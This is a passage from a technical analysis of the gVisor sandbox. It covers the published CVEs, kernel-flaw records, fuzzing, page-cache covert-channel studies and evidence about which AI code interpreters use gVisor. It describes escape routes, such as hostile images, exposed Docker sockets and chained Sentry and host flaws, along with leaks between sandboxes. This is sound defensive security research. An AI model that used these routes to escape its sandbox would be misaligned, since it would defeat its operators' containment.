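Only the first two describe what protected users in 2020. The others are predictions about an attack that never took place. The last is also complicated by the Sentry's link to the network, which is itself a packet socket on the host, of the same family as the vulnerable code. An attacker who controlled the Sentry would already have such a socket and so would not need the capability to create one. Voznika wrote that several restrictions would have stopped this attack, including the seccomp filter. The filter's limits on what the Sentry may do with an open socket would probably have mattered most.

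Google still advised customers who used gVisor to update their machines. Each machine also runs system containers outside the sandbox, and those remained exposed until the host kernel had the fix.

### The record of Linux flaws

gVisor's developers publish a list of high-impact flaws on their website. In August 2026 it had 109 entries going back to 2016, and the developers classed 105 of them, or 96 percent, as defended. Almost half the entries date from 2025 and 2026.

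The project compiled the list itself, choosing critical threats that Google had highlighted in its security bulletins for Google Kubernetes Engine, its commercial Kubernetes service. Google sells gVisor as part of that service, under the name GKE Sandbox. In a notice of 14 May 2026 about a container escape called Fragnesia, Google told customers that clusters using GKE Sandbox were not affected and recommended the product (Google Cloud, *Security bulletins*, 2026). Google would gain little from telling customers they were safe when they were not, so the individual verdicts are probably sound.

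The percentage is harder to interpret. The developers say their list of flaws is not comprehensive, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov count about 3,500 Linux kernel CVEs in the two years to May 2026 alone. The list consists mainly of flaws that let code in a container take over the machine, which is the kind of attack gVisor was built to stop, and it excludes flaws that exist only in gVisor.

Many of the entries are also similar. About forty concern Linux's packet filter or its packet scheduler, which decides the order in which packets leave the machine. Another ten concern io_uring. gVisor avoids the first group because a script's network calls go to netstack, and the second because the Sentry does not offer io_uring. A few design decisions account for almost half the list, so the 105 successes amount to far fewer independent tests. But they do show that those decisions kept scripts away from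 the parts of Linux where researchers have been finding the most serious flaws.

"Defended" means that the flaw does not let a script break out of gVisor, though the attack may still succeed inside the sandbox. One entry is a flaw in the download library curl, and another is the danger of loading machine-learning models in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions. These entries mean little for a code interpreter, because its users can already run their own code in the sandbox.

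The label also covers only attacks by the script itself. GhostLock, one of the 2026 entries, is a flaw in the kernel code behind futex, the host call that the Sentry makes most often. A script cannot trigger it directly because it does not control which futex calls reach the host. The entry does not cover an attacker inside the Sentry, who could make those calls and would succeed unless the filter blocked the flawed operation. The entry for Januscape, a flaw in KVM, does not distinguish gVisor on systrap from gVisor on the KVM platform.

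In the four remaining cases gVisor's design did not prevent the attack:

| Flaw | Developers' verdict | Would a virtual machine have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A race in how runc prepares a container's files, which runsc handled similarly | Patched | No |
| Retbleed, a processor flaw that leaks kernel memory | Needs a fix outside gVisor | No |
| Mishandled links in a malicious container image, on hosts with GPU support | Patched | Yes |
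| Access to other customers' data on a shared NVIDIA GPU | Patched | Yes |

The answers in the last column are the developers' own. Both cases in which they concede an advantage to virtual machines involve GPUs, which matters to a provider deciding whether to offer GPUs.

### How much host code runs

Anjali and colleagues measured how much of the Linux kernel runs while a sandbox is working, on a server with Linux 5.4.13. They tested plain Linux, ordinary containers, Firecracker 0.19.1 and gVisor's release of 27 January 2020 on the KVM platform. Each ran processor, network, memory and file workloads for ten minutes. The researchers used a coverage tool to record every line of kernel code that ran, then subtracted the lines that an idle machine also runs.

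| Set-up | Kernel lines run at least once | Share of 806,318 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Linux | 63,163 | 7.83% |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.59% |
| Ordinary containers | 90,595 | 11.23% |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.31% |

gVisor ran slightly more host code than the containers it is meant to improve on, and most of it was the same code. The researchers concluded that gVisor duplicates many kernel functions without ceasing to depend on the originals. Even with its own network stack, it used much of the host's network code, partly because the host checks packets before forwarding them.

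In the memory test, the kernel function that maps new memory ran more than a million times for the ordinary container and 5,382 times for gVisor. The Sentry requests memory from the host in 16-megabyte pieces, so a script that allocates a gigabyte in small portions causes only 64 requests to the host.

The researchers suggested that more code means potentially more risk. Farrow (2020), in an article on isolation systems, identified this as the assumption needed to treat their measurement as a measure of security. The assumption is reasonable up to a point, since code that never runs cannot be exploited. But besides running a faulty line, an exploit usually needs an unusual value, an odd combination of open files and sockets, or precise timing between two threads. In an ordinary container, the script sets the address, size and flags of each memory request, and the host kernel acts on them.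 Under gVisor, the same kernel lines run, but the Sentry sets those values. A flaw that only an unusual size can trigger would count equally in both rows of the table, but only the script in the ordinary container could supply that size directly.

Coverage also misses code that an attacker could run but a benchmark does not. The container in this study could have used many parts of the kernel unrelated to copying files or streaming data, so its 90,595 lines are a minimum. gVisor's figure is also a minimum, but the filter limits how much more kernel code an attacker could reach, even from inside the Sentry. The study therefore understates the difference between the two. According to the study, such benchmarks give only a hint about security, and stronger claims would need richer workloads.

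*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) counted calls to host kernel functions, taking into account which functions were called, and got a different ranking. gVisor again scored higher than the researchers expected, but Firecracker made the most calls of all the systems they tested. Firecracker had ranked best of three sandboxes in the earlier measurement, so this kind of measure is a poor basis for choosing between them.

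The 2020 result shows that scripts running in gVisor can still affect the host kernel. A script determines what its packets contain, when they leave and which files the Sentry has to fetch. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) studies leaks through the page cache, where Linux keeps recently read file data. It notes that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of files on the host. Two sandboxes that read the same library file may therefore use the same cached copy, which can give one of them clues about what the other has been reading. This can happen without a flaw in the Sentry or a forbidden host call.

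### Settings that expose more

Everything above assumes a sandbox with few connections to the host. Several settings add connections, and operators usually choose them for speed or because a program will not run without them.

GPU access adds the most complicated code. A program controls an NVIDIA GPU through ioctl calls to NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the host kernel. gVisor has no driver of its own, so the Sentry acts as a proxy, adjusting the commands it recognises where necessary and passing them to the real driver. The developers generally avoid passing specialised interfaces like this through to the host, but they made a deliberate exception for GPUs. The driver then acts on many values that the script chose, so the script may be able to exploit a flaw in the driver even if the Sentry has none. Perot also lists GPU proxying among the features for which gVisor loosens its filter.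 The spreadsheet job doesn't need a GPU, and a provider can leave the feature off for such jobs or run the jobs that need it on separate machines.

Host networking, which is off by default, replaces netstack with the host's own TCP/IP code. It is faster, but it requires the Sentry to create sockets on the host, which accounts for the 15 additional system calls allowed by the 2019 filter. It also gives up much of netstack's protection against Linux networking flaws, which make up most of those on record.

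Directfs lets the Sentry open files itself within the directories it has been given, whereas in strict mode the Gofer opens them. An attacker who took over the Sentry could then use the host's file-system code more directly. The profiling option, which developers use to find slow code, also loosens the system-call filter and is unsuitable for production servers.

An operator can also give a sandbox access to individual devices or to Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Access to a device lets the script reach the device's driver in the host kernel. A socket connects the script to whatever program is listening at the other end, and gVisor has no control over what that program does in response. Through Docker's control socket, for example, the script can make Docker start a new container outside gVisor with full access to the host's files.

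## Which flaws have been published in gVisor itself?

By October 2026 gVisor had nine CVEs, only one of which is recorded as giving an attacker control of the host. stack.watch's *Google Gvisor* page, which collects public vulnerability records, lists three from 2018, none from the following five years and six since May 2024. The scores use the CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10.

| CVE | Component | Precondition | Effect | Score | Fix |
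|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018-16359 | Filter on host calls | None stated | Renaming files on the host | 6.8 | 23 August 2018 |
| 2018-19333 | Shared memory in the Sentry | None stated | Overwriting memory of root processes in the same sandbox | 9.8 | 1 November 2018 |
| 2018-20168 | Page tables | A crafted program | Crash | None listed | 22 August 2018 |
| 2023-7258 | Mount tracking in the Sentry | Root in the sandbox, with permission to mount | Crash of the sandbox | 6.5 | Commit 6a112c60 |
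| 2024-10026 | Hashing of network identifiers | Remote attacker | Revealing a local IP address and a per-boot identifier | 5.3 | None named |
| 2024-10603 | Choice of TCP and UDP source ports | Remote attacker, in some circumstances | Predicting port numbers | 5.3 | None named |
| 2025-2713 | runsc | Unprivileged local user | Access to restricted files | 6.8 or 7.8 | Release 20240325.0 |
| 2026-96812 | Gofer | Control of the container image, and a host with CUSE enabled | Root on the host | 8.8 | Commit 573a9e73 |
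| 2026-95702 | File-system code in the Sentry | Standard container privileges | Running code in the Sentry | 8.5 | Release 20260831.0 |

The scores are a poor guide to how much each flaw matters to a provider. The highest belongs to CVE-2018-19333, which did not let an attacker leave the sandbox, while the flaw that gave root on the host scored a full point less. Raters also disagree about the same flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-2713 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives Google's rating of 6.8, which counts only the loss of confidential data. OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025), from a database of flaws in open-source software, gives 7.8 under an older version of the standard, on the assumption that an attacker could also change data and disrupt service. AKAOMA's *CVE-2023-7258 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2024) lists Google's individual ratings for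 that flaw, which work out at 4.8 because Google judged the attack to be complex and to depend on another user's action.

Three of the nine flaws are mistakes about when to release a resource. A kernel typically counts how many parts of it still use an object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. Go frees ordinary Go data automatically, but the Sentry has to keep its own counts for things that Linux releases at a defined moment, such as a mount or a piece of shared memory. Errors in those counts caused CVE-2018-19333 and CVE-2023-7258, and in CVE-2026-95702 the Sentry freed the same memory twice. Go therefore limits this class of bug to resources the Sentry manages by hand, but does not eliminate it.

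The filter in CVE-2018-16359 applies to gVisor's own processes, not the script, so an attacker would presumably have had to take over one of those processes first. The two flaws published in January 2025 concern network traffic. The operator of a website that a script contacted might have used them to work out the sandbox's internal address or to recognise the same sandbox on a later visit. Neither flaw gives access to a user's files.

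Fixes usually came out before the CVEs were published. gVisor numbers its releases by date, which shows that the fix for CVE-2025-2713 was released in March 2024, a year before the CVE. The fix for CVE-2026-95702 preceded its CVE by 39 days. A provider that updates only when a new CVE is published can run a flawed version for months after a fixed one is available.

### A host device reached through the Gofer

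On Linux, a device file is a file system entry that gives programs access to a kernel driver. A program that opens it can exchange data with the driver and send it ioctl commands. Container images can also include device files. In gVisor, such a file should not give access to the host's driver unless the operator has chosen to expose that device.

In CVE-2026-96812, published on 25 September 2026, gVisor broke this rule for one device, /dev/cuse. CUSE is a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program act as a device driver. If an image contained a file for this device, the Gofer opened the real one on the host and passed the connection into the sandbox. According to stack.watch, the attacker could then register a device on the host and use it to corrupt the memory of a helper program that manages devices, thereby gaining root.

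This attack needs no flaw in the Sentry, and the filter on the Sentry's host calls does not stop it. The Gofer opens files and connections on the Sentry's behalf, so an open connection to a powerful host driver bypasses both the Sentry and the filter. The flaw was in the check that decides which files the Gofer may hand over, and Go's memory safety does not prevent mistakes in that kind of check.

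A code interpreter does not normally meet the preconditions if the provider builds the image and users can only run scripts in it. The record lists "container image deployment privileges" as a requirement, and those users do not have them. On a platform that lets customers bring their own images, as many services for AI agents do, any customer could be the attacker. A provider that builds its image on a third party's also depends on what that party put in it. Hosts without CUSE were not exposed in either case, and since few servers need CUSE, leaving it out of the host kernel is a simple precaution.

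### Code execution inside the Sentry

CVE-2026-95702, published on 9 October 2026, affected every platform. The flaw was in the overlay file system, which stores changes in a separate layer on top of a read-only layer of files. In some circumstances, the file system released the same piece of the memory file twice. The memory file is the host file from which the Sentry supplies the sandbox's memory.

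If a kernel releases the same piece of memory twice, it can then give that memory to two owners, and one can overwrite data the other relies on. Go's garbage collector prevents this for Go's own objects, but it does not manage the memory file. An attacker could use the flaw to run code in the Sentry's process on the host.

A hostile user of a code interpreter does meet this precondition, because a script has standard container privileges even when the provider builds the image. This flaw was therefore more pressing than the other for anyone who runs strangers' Python code, although its score is slightly lower.

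The attacker would still have been bound by the Sentry's restrictions, which stack.watch describes as the host's seccomp filter and namespaces. This confinement is part of gVisor's design, but the record describes no attempt to get through it. How much protection it gives depends on the configuration. With directfs on, the developers had to let the Sentry make a number of file calls that the filter had previously denied, including openat, which opens files by path (gVisor, 2023). They required openat to refuse to follow a symbolic link (a file that points to another path) at the end of the path, and they gave the Sentry no access to the host's /proc directory.

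If each user has a separate sandbox, the attacker would at first gain little beyond their own files and whatever else the provider had connected to that sandbox. To reach the host, they would need a second flaw, such as GhostLock if the filter did not block it.

### Flaws in the preparation of a container

gVisor's own list of high-impact flaws marks three as "patched". The list dates from August 2026, before the two CVEs of that autumn. In all three cases the weakness lay outside the Sentry's handling of system calls.

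The oldest flaw, from 2021, was a race condition in runc, and runsc had a similar problem because it handled mount paths in a similar way. Before a container starts, the runtime mounts directories at certain paths in the container's file tree. An attacker who replaces one of those paths with a symbolic link at the right moment may cause the runtime to mount a directory from the host instead. The attacker has to be able to change the files while the runtime is working on them, so a provider that starts each job with fresh files, shared with no running container, leaves little opportunity for this attack.

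A 2024 flaw let a malicious image use symbolic links to read arbitrary files on the host. According to the entry, the flaw affects only containers with GPU support and "occurs outside of the container sandbox". As with CVE-2026-96812, the attacker has to supply the image, which they can't do if the provider builds it.

The third flaw, from 2026, let one customer read and change another's data on a shared NVIDIA GPU. It has a score of 8.2 and no CVE number. A provider can avoid this exposure by not dividing one GPU among customers.

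gVisor can also do nothing about programs that act on an image before it starts. Google Cloud published a bulletin in 2026 about flaws in containerd, the program that unpacks images on each machine and then calls runsc. One allowed an attacker to read host files through the command that displays a container's logs, and another let a malicious image exhaust containerd's memory. Google warned that its gVisor service did not protect against host compromise by these routes, because containerd processes an image's labels and device mounts on the host before it calls gVisor. These flaws count as containerd's and appear nowhere in gVisor's total.

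Hostile images are thus the most common published way to get past gVisor. An AI assistant's code interpreter is well placed to avoid them, because its users need to run arbitrary code but seldom need to choose the operating-system files around it.

### Which bugs get a number

A total of nine is small for a kernel that answers well over 200 system calls, and part of the reason is the project's rule for assigning CVEs. As the rule stood in July 2026, gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* set three conditions:

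- The problem generally has to cross the boundary of the sandbox.
- The attacker must not control the sandbox's configuration from the start.
- The problem has to be specific to gVisor, so that it would not occur in another sandbox.

The developers sort problems by effect and by what the attacker controls beforehand. A problem is in scope if it lets an attacker run code on the host, read host files, send data out against the configuration, or crash the host or another sandbox. This applies whether the attacker is on a remote machine, is an ordinary user or root in the sandbox, or supplies the image. Attackers who can change the sandbox's specification or gVisor's settings are out of scope, because they could use those to request access to the host.

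In the worked examples, the project assigns a CVE if packets from another machine crash the sandbox, but not if a script crashes its own sandbox by allocating too much memory. It also assigns none if an unprivileged user inside a sandbox becomes root there. If an operator turns on host networking and an attacker then exploits Linux's network code, the project regards the flaw as Linux's.

Under this rule, an exploit of the Sentry alone is also not an escape. The developers call it "a notable bug", but a reporter has to demonstrate an effect on the host beyond both layers. Taken literally, this would exclude CVE-2026-95702, which stopped at the filter, and CVE-2018-19333, CVE-2018-20168 and CVE-2023-7258 would probably get no number today either. But the rule applies only "in general", and people can request a number through Google's bug-reporting programme, so exceptions are possible. The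 nine CVEs are therefore not a count of any one kind of flaw, and their distribution over the years is weak evidence of whether gVisor is becoming safer.

The rule is defensible for a project meant to keep code inside a sandbox. But a bug confined to one sandbox is still serious if a provider puts several users in that sandbox, against the developers' advice. It also matters if it gives an attacker control of the Sentry, because the attacker then needs only one more flaw to escape. CVE counts don't show how often the Sentry has been compromised.

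The list does not contain every flaw that reached the host. Cybersecurity Help's *Race condition in gVisor* (2018) describes a bug in which the Sentry's cached view of the file tree could stop matching the actual files. An attacker inside a container could use this to overwrite files on the host. The entry is dated 1 November 2018, rates the flaw as medium and has no CVE number.

Google wrote the rule when it alone governed the project. Under the plan that Perot and Chen announced, organisations will vote on the governance documents, which include the policies on embargoes and disclosure. A broader membership could decide to assign CVE numbers to Sentry exploits routinely, which would raise the count of published flaws without any change in the code.

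### Searching for bugs with G-Fuzz

Bugs that stay inside the sandbox are found mainly by fuzzing, which is automatic testing with generated input. A kernel fuzzer runs sequences of system calls, keeps those that reach new code, alters them and runs them again until something crashes. Syzkaller, the standard tool, does this for Linux and gVisor. It covers a kernel broadly but is slow to reach specific code, such as code that a patch has just changed.

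Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *G-Fuzz*, extended Syzkaller so that a developer can aim it at a chosen line of gVisor's code. The method has three parts:

1. Before the test, G-Fuzz finds the code from which the program can reach that line and calculates how far away each part is. This took 97 seconds on average. AFLGo, an existing tool for ordinary programs, needed nearly 19 hours.
2. Eight rules select system calls that are likely to lead to the line. During the test, G-Fuzz uses a call more often if it has brought the input closer.
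3. G-Fuzz alternates between altering the inputs that came closest and exploring new code. It switches after five minutes without progress in the first activity, or ten in the second.

The researchers compared G-Fuzz with Syzkaller on 130 targets in gVisor: 50 random places, 50 places that patches had changed and 30 known bugs. They ran each fuzzer 20 times on each target, for 24 hours per run, or 72 hours for the known bugs. At least one fuzzer reached 59 of the targets, and G-Fuzz did better than Syzkaller on 58 of those. G-Fuzz took 0.92 hours on average to reach one of the random targets, while Syzkaller took 20.57. The researchers also built a version of Syzkaller with AFLGo's search strategy, and G-Fuzz did better than it on 53 targets.

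No fuzzer reached the other 71 targets in any run. These include 19 of the 30 known bugs, for which the researchers already had programs that triggered the crash. Finding no bugs by fuzzing a part of the Sentry is therefore weak evidence that the part is sound.

The team ran G-Fuzz on Ant Group's modified gVisor, concentrating on places where the public version had had bugs. It found seven new flaws, which Ant's developers confirmed. Two are classed as buffer overflows, but their error messages come from Go's bounds checks. The Sentry stopped, which ended the sandbox, whereas a kernel written in C might have written past the end of the buffer. The other five were a stack overflow, a logic error, a floating-point error and two concurrency bugs.

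Li and colleagues say the typical effect is denial of service, because a malicious process can crash gVisor and everything in the container. They add that a race condition might allow an attacker to gain privileges. One of the concurrency bugs caused an error in Go's memory allocator, which suggests that the allocator's records had become corrupt. That is more worrying than a failed bounds check. The researchers published only some of the details for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven flaws also affected the public version. They also used an older version of gVisor, with KVM and ptrace as its platforms, so the results do not cover systrap.

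### Leaks through the page cache

*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (July 2026) describes a leak that requires no bug. Reading a page that is already in the host's page cache is much faster than fetching it from disk, so an attacker in one sandbox can time a read from a shared file and infer whether someone else has read that page recently. Sandboxes share files in this way when a provider starts them all from one Python image.

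The researchers first tested whether two cooperating sandboxes could communicate this way. The sender read one of two agreed pages to signal a 0 or a 1, and the receiver timed both.

| Set-up | Bits per second | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Docker container | 478 | 0% |
| gVisor on KVM | 357 | 0.06% |
| gVisor on systrap | 291 | 1.96% |

At the systrap rate, a 10-kilobyte spreadsheet would take about four and a half minutes to send without error correction. A script in a sandbox without network access could in principle pass a user's figures to a cooperating script in a sandbox that has it. Both sandboxes would have to be on the same machine for long enough, which is unlikely for jobs of a few seconds but more plausible for sessions that stay open. The test machine also had a hard disk, where reads that miss the cache are especially slow and so easy to recognise.

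The second test involved a victim who did not cooperate. The researchers ran a WordPress site with a MySQL database and tried to tell which of six actions a user had just performed, such as logging in or publishing a post. They recorded which pages of the database program each action loaded, using 30 repetitions, and then classified 50 new trials per action. They identified the action correctly in 97.7 percent of trials on systrap and 49.7 percent on KVM, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. Accuracy on KVM ranged from 100 percent for publishing a post to zero for adding a user.

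*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* attributes the lower figure on KVM to noise from hardware virtualisation. That may be right, but KVM had fewer errors than systrap in the communication test, which ran on a different machine with an older gVisor release. Choosing KVM as a defence would therefore be premature.

The conditions of the WordPress test favoured the attacker. Before each trial, the researchers stopped the application, cleared the cached pages, restarted the application and let it perform one action. They cleared the cache with a container that filled the host's memory and ran under ordinary runc, outside gVisor. That step would be much harder for a script with a strict memory limit, which might have to wait for other activity to push the pages out. But background activity does not in itself protect against the attack. When the researchers limited a machine to 8 gigabytes of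 memory and ran up to 60 programs that constantly read files, the difference between cached and uncached reads grew.

For a code interpreter, the likely loss is small. An attacker might learn that someone on the machine has just loaded a library for statistics or for reading PDF files. The attacker could not read the figures in that person's spreadsheet this way without being able to open the same file on the host. On a server with many short jobs, the attacker would also find it hard to tell whose activity they had seen.

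The effective defences are in the storage rather than the sandbox. Virtual machines also leaked when their files or disk images passed through the host's page cache. In tests with Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine, a page that another container had just read loaded 1.7 to 2.8 times faster when the host cached the underlying disk file. The speedup disappeared when the researchers made the host bypass its cache (direct I/O) or gave the containers storage on a dedicated disk. They did not test these two remedies with gVisor, whose Sentry and Gofer work with host files rather than a virtual disk. A provider could get a similar effect by giving each customer a separate copy of the image, so that no two customers read the same host file, but this uses more disk space and memory.

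The leak also affects ordinary containers and some virtual machines, so it would not qualify for a gVisor CVE.

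## Who runs AI-written code in gVisor, and how do we know?

Anthropic and Tencent have said publicly that they run AI-written code in gVisor. For ChatGPT, which has the best-known code interpreter, the evidence is mostly what people have seen from inside its containers.

A provider knows what it runs, but its public statements may be vague or years old. gVisor's developers receive code and bug reports from companies that use it, so they are well placed to know who those companies are, but they also benefit from a long list of users. An outsider who runs commands in a sandbox can observe the real system, but only from the inside and on one machine. All three kinds of evidence can go out of date, because a provider can replace its sandbox without telling anyone.

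| Service | Best public evidence for gVisor | Date |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, code execution | Anthropic's own statement | May 2026 |
| Tencent, training of AI agents | Tencent's own statement | April 2026 |
| GKE Sandbox, App Engine, Cloud Run (first generation) | Google's documentation and gVisor's developers | 2024 to 2026 |
| Modal, computing for developers | gVisor's list of users, quoting Modal | November 2026 |
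| ChatGPT, code interpreter | Outside observation | June 2026 |
| Claude Managed Agents | Outside analysis | April 2026 |
| Claude Code on the web | Outside observation, apparently out of date | October 2025 |
| Gemini, code execution | Unnamed person who claimed to work on it | March 2025 |

### ChatGPT and the kernel from 2016

OpenAI pays outsiders who report security flaws, and the program's rules explain how to tell whether code is running inside ChatGPT's sandbox. Willison quoted these rules in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* in November 2024 and found them more useful than OpenAI's official documentation. Anyone who believes they have run code outside the sandbox must submit the kernel's version and build date. If these are 4.4.0 and 10 January 2016, the code is still running inside the sandbox.

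That version and date are hard-coded in gVisor's source code. A program gets them with the system call uname, and the Sentry returns the same values whatever kernel the host runs. In an ordinary container, uname would return the host kernel's real version, which on a maintained server would be years newer.

Linux 4.4 came out on that day in 2016, but the Sentry shares no code with it, so the version number can't be used to tell which flaws the sandbox has. It is not evidence that OpenAI was running a kernel with years of unpatched flaws. The text also doesn't prove that the sandbox is gVisor, because another system that imitates Linux could return it. A machine with an old kernel could also report 4.4.0, though it is unlikely to have the same build time to the second.

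The rules mention two more signs: the user inside the container is called "sandbox", and no other user has any processes. Both come from how OpenAI set up the container and would look the same under Docker without gVisor.

### The joke boot messages

*Tearing into ChatGPT's container environment*, a blog post of 8 June 2026, shows gVisor's startup log from a container on ChatGPT's paid Plus plan. When a computer starts, its kernel logs the hardware it finds and the services it starts. The host's log could help an attacker, so the Sentry returns an invented one. It begins "Starting gVisor..." and continues with jokes, such as mounting "deweydecimalfs" or rewriting the operating system in JavaScript.

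The log is stronger evidence than the version number because it names gVisor, and there is no reason for other software to print the same text. But the observer saw the log only through a language model, and a model that had read gVisor's public source code could reproduce the log's jokes without running anything. Willison (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* that ChatGPT also displays a record of the commands it ran, which the model can't fake.

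The June post contains two other pieces of evidence that a model would be less likely to invent. The Linux kernel generates a file that describes the processor to programs. gVisor fills part of this file with fixed values, including a cache size of 8,192 kilobytes, and the file in ChatGPT's container had those values. A small test program queried the processor directly, which requires no system call, and found a cache of 49,152 kilobytes.

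The other trace is an error message. When a program used up the container's memory, the whole sandbox stopped, its files disappeared, and ChatGPT received an error that named containerManager.WaitPID, an internal function of runsc. Together, the boot log and this error make it very likely that the container ran in gVisor.

The processor information also listed Microsoft's hypervisor, so gVisor was running inside a virtual machine, probably on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In January, Willison had traced a file download by ChatGPT to an Azure address in Iowa. gVisor's guide recommends systrap for virtual machines, but neither author determined which gVisor platform OpenAI uses.

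An observation of this kind describes only the machine that served the session. The June post describes sessions a few hours apart that ran on processors from two generations, one from 2014 and the other from 2019. OpenAI's fleet is evidently mixed, and some sessions could in principle run in a different sandbox.

### What ChatGPT's containers could do from January 2026

ChatGPT's code interpreter originally ran only Python, although a Python script could start other programs. On 26 January 2026, Willison described a much larger environment that OpenAI had introduced without documenting it:

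- ChatGPT could run commands in Bash, the usual Linux command language.
- It could run programs in ten further languages, including JavaScript, Java, Go and C.
- It could install packages for Python and JavaScript through a proxy, a server that fetches them on the container's behalf.
- It could download a file from the web into the container, if the file's address had already come up in the conversation.

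The container still could not open network connections to the outside by itself. Free accounts had the new features too.

A sandbox for this environment has to support compilers and package installers as well as Python, so it must handle a wider range of system calls. The proxy adds another risk because gVisor does not protect services outside the sandbox.

Willison's post does not mention gVisor. Its file listings show the user names "root" and "oai", whereas the 2024 rules included only "sandbox", so OpenAI had rebuilt at least part of the environment. In the June post, ChatGPT compiled and ran programs in C, one of the new languages, so the traces of gVisor in that post come from the rebuilt containers.

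That container reported 56 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. But in a test that ran the same calculation on more and more threads at once, it did only about as much work as four processors could, which suggests that OpenAI limits each container's share of a larger machine. The memory limit was real, since the sandbox stopped after a program had taken 3,520 megabytes.

OpenAI also rents developers a code interpreter for their own products. It runs code in containers with 1, 4, 16 or 64 gigabytes of memory, which expire after 20 minutes without use. The service's manual, *Code Interpreter*, calls a container "a fully sandboxed virtual machine" and does not name gVisor. That description would fit gVisor inside a virtual machine, as in the June observation, but it would fit a microVM equally well. This service may also differ from ChatGPT's code interpreter.

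### OpenAI's own words

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (5 June 2024) describes how the company protects unreleased models on the Azure machines where it does its research. OpenAI writes, "For some higher-risk tasks we use gVisor", but does not say which tasks. The article does not cover ChatGPT's code interpreter.

gVisor's list of users, as it stood on 28 November 2026, repeats the phrase about higher-risk tasks and adds "such as code execution". Those words are the project's own. They may be based on direct knowledge, since OpenAI contributes code to gVisor, but readers should not take them for a statement by OpenAI.

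Perot and Chen announced gVisor's donation in a post on 2 October 2026. They named OpenAI among the large technology companies that have adopted gVisor and adapted it to their needs, and said they expected OpenAI to keep contributing. A month later, MacAndrew reported that Google had named OpenAI as an outside user, but this adds little evidence because both statements come from Google employees. OpenAI was very probably still using gVisor somewhere in autumn 2026, though neither statement mentions ChatGPT.

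Other evidence suggests that OpenAI may be moving towards microVMs. In the talk *From fork() to Fleet*, Bhardwaj (2026), an engineer who works on OpenAI's infrastructure for agents, explained gVisor's design and then recommended microVMs. In Bhardwaj's experience, teams try containers or gVisor first and later find that their agents need a complete Linux machine. The Stack, a technology news site, dated the talk to 1 July and took it as a description of OpenAI's own approach, but the talk presents a general design and does not identify the sandbox that ChatGPT uses. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for research workloads that run model-written code, but did not name the technology.

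The latest direct evidence that ChatGPT used gVisor is from June 2026, six months ago. OpenAI could have replaced it since then, at least for some users.

### Google's cloud services

Google's use of gVisor in its cloud is well documented. In *New to this group*, Pallapothu (2024) asked the gVisor mailing list how widely companies used gVisor in production. Etienne Perot replied on 29 February 2024 that it powered App Engine, Cloud Run and GKE Sandbox, and that Google also used it internally. The same three services were still on gVisor's list in November 2026.

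All three run code that customers supply, which for App Engine and Cloud Run means web applications. These services show that gVisor can run strangers' programs at scale. They don't show how much of that code comes from AI, because Google generally cannot know whether a person or a model wrote it.

Google has since built products specifically for AI agents on this base. GKE Agent Sandbox uses gVisor to isolate each agent in its own environment. Agent Substrate, which Bradstock announced as generally available on 5 November 2026, saves an agent's session while the agent waits for a model, a tool or a person, and lets other work use the machine in the meantime. According to MacAndrew, it can run on gVisor or on microVMs from Cloud Hypervisor, another open-source project, so a company that says it uses Agent Substrate may not be using gVisor.

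### Why Cloud Run has two environments

The same caution applies to Cloud Run, which has used gVisor only for part of its work since Google introduced a second environment. Google Cloud's *Select an execution environment for services* describes the two:

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | gVisor | MicroVM |
| System calls | Most | All |
| Starting a new instance | Fast | Slower for some services |
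| Speed under sustained load | Generally slower | Generally faster |
| Network file systems | Not among its listed features | Supported |
| Price | Same | Same |

Google offers the second environment mainly for programs that gVisor cannot run or slows down. Some need a system call that the Sentry lacks, or a network file system. Others work in gVisor but use the processor or network so heavily that the customer would notice the difference. Google notes in particular that the microVM's network is faster on connections that lose packets.

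Cloud Run's first generation remains useful for services that receive infrequent requests. Cloud Run can shut down all instances of such a service and start one when the next request arrives, so the user has to wait for it to start. A short data-analysis job follows the same pattern.

Customers can choose an environment. If they don't, Google Cloud selects one based on the features the service uses. Cloud Run jobs, which run to completion without serving requests, always use the second generation. So even Google, which has the most experience with gVisor, does not treat it as suitable for every program.

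On 9 July, *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026) announced a public preview of a Cloud Run feature for AI-written code. Being part of Cloud Run doesn't show that the feature uses gVisor, because the service as a whole uses both kinds of isolation.

### Gemini

Google also has its own code interpreter, in Gemini, but the evidence that it uses gVisor is much weaker. *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 27 March 2025) reports that security researchers obtained part of Gemini's source code at a Google bug-hunting event.

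In a Hacker News discussion of the report *We hacked Gemini's Python sandbox and leaked its source code*, one commenter claimed to work on the system. Asked how quickly it created new sandboxes, the commenter replied "We actually use gVisor" and noted that this was also in the report. The commenter used a pseudonym and stressed that the opinions were personal.

The claim is plausible because Google developed gVisor, uses it internally, and would have little reason to choose another company's sandbox. But the reply is 20 months old, and gVisor's entry for Google lists the three cloud services but not Gemini. The evidence supports saying only that Gemini's Python sandbox probably used gVisor in early 2025.

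### Anthropic

Anthropic has given the clearest account of any AI company. Its article *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude runs code in claude.ai, the company's chat service, "in a gVisor container on isolated infrastructure". The code runs entirely on Anthropic's servers, and its files last for one session. Willison (2026) welcomed the article in a post of the same title on 30 May, just after it appeared, because sandbox products seldom come with thorough documentation.

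The account covers three products, and only claude.ai uses gVisor. Claude Code, a programming assistant, relies on the operating system's own restrictions when it runs on the user's computer (Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux). Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's desktop.

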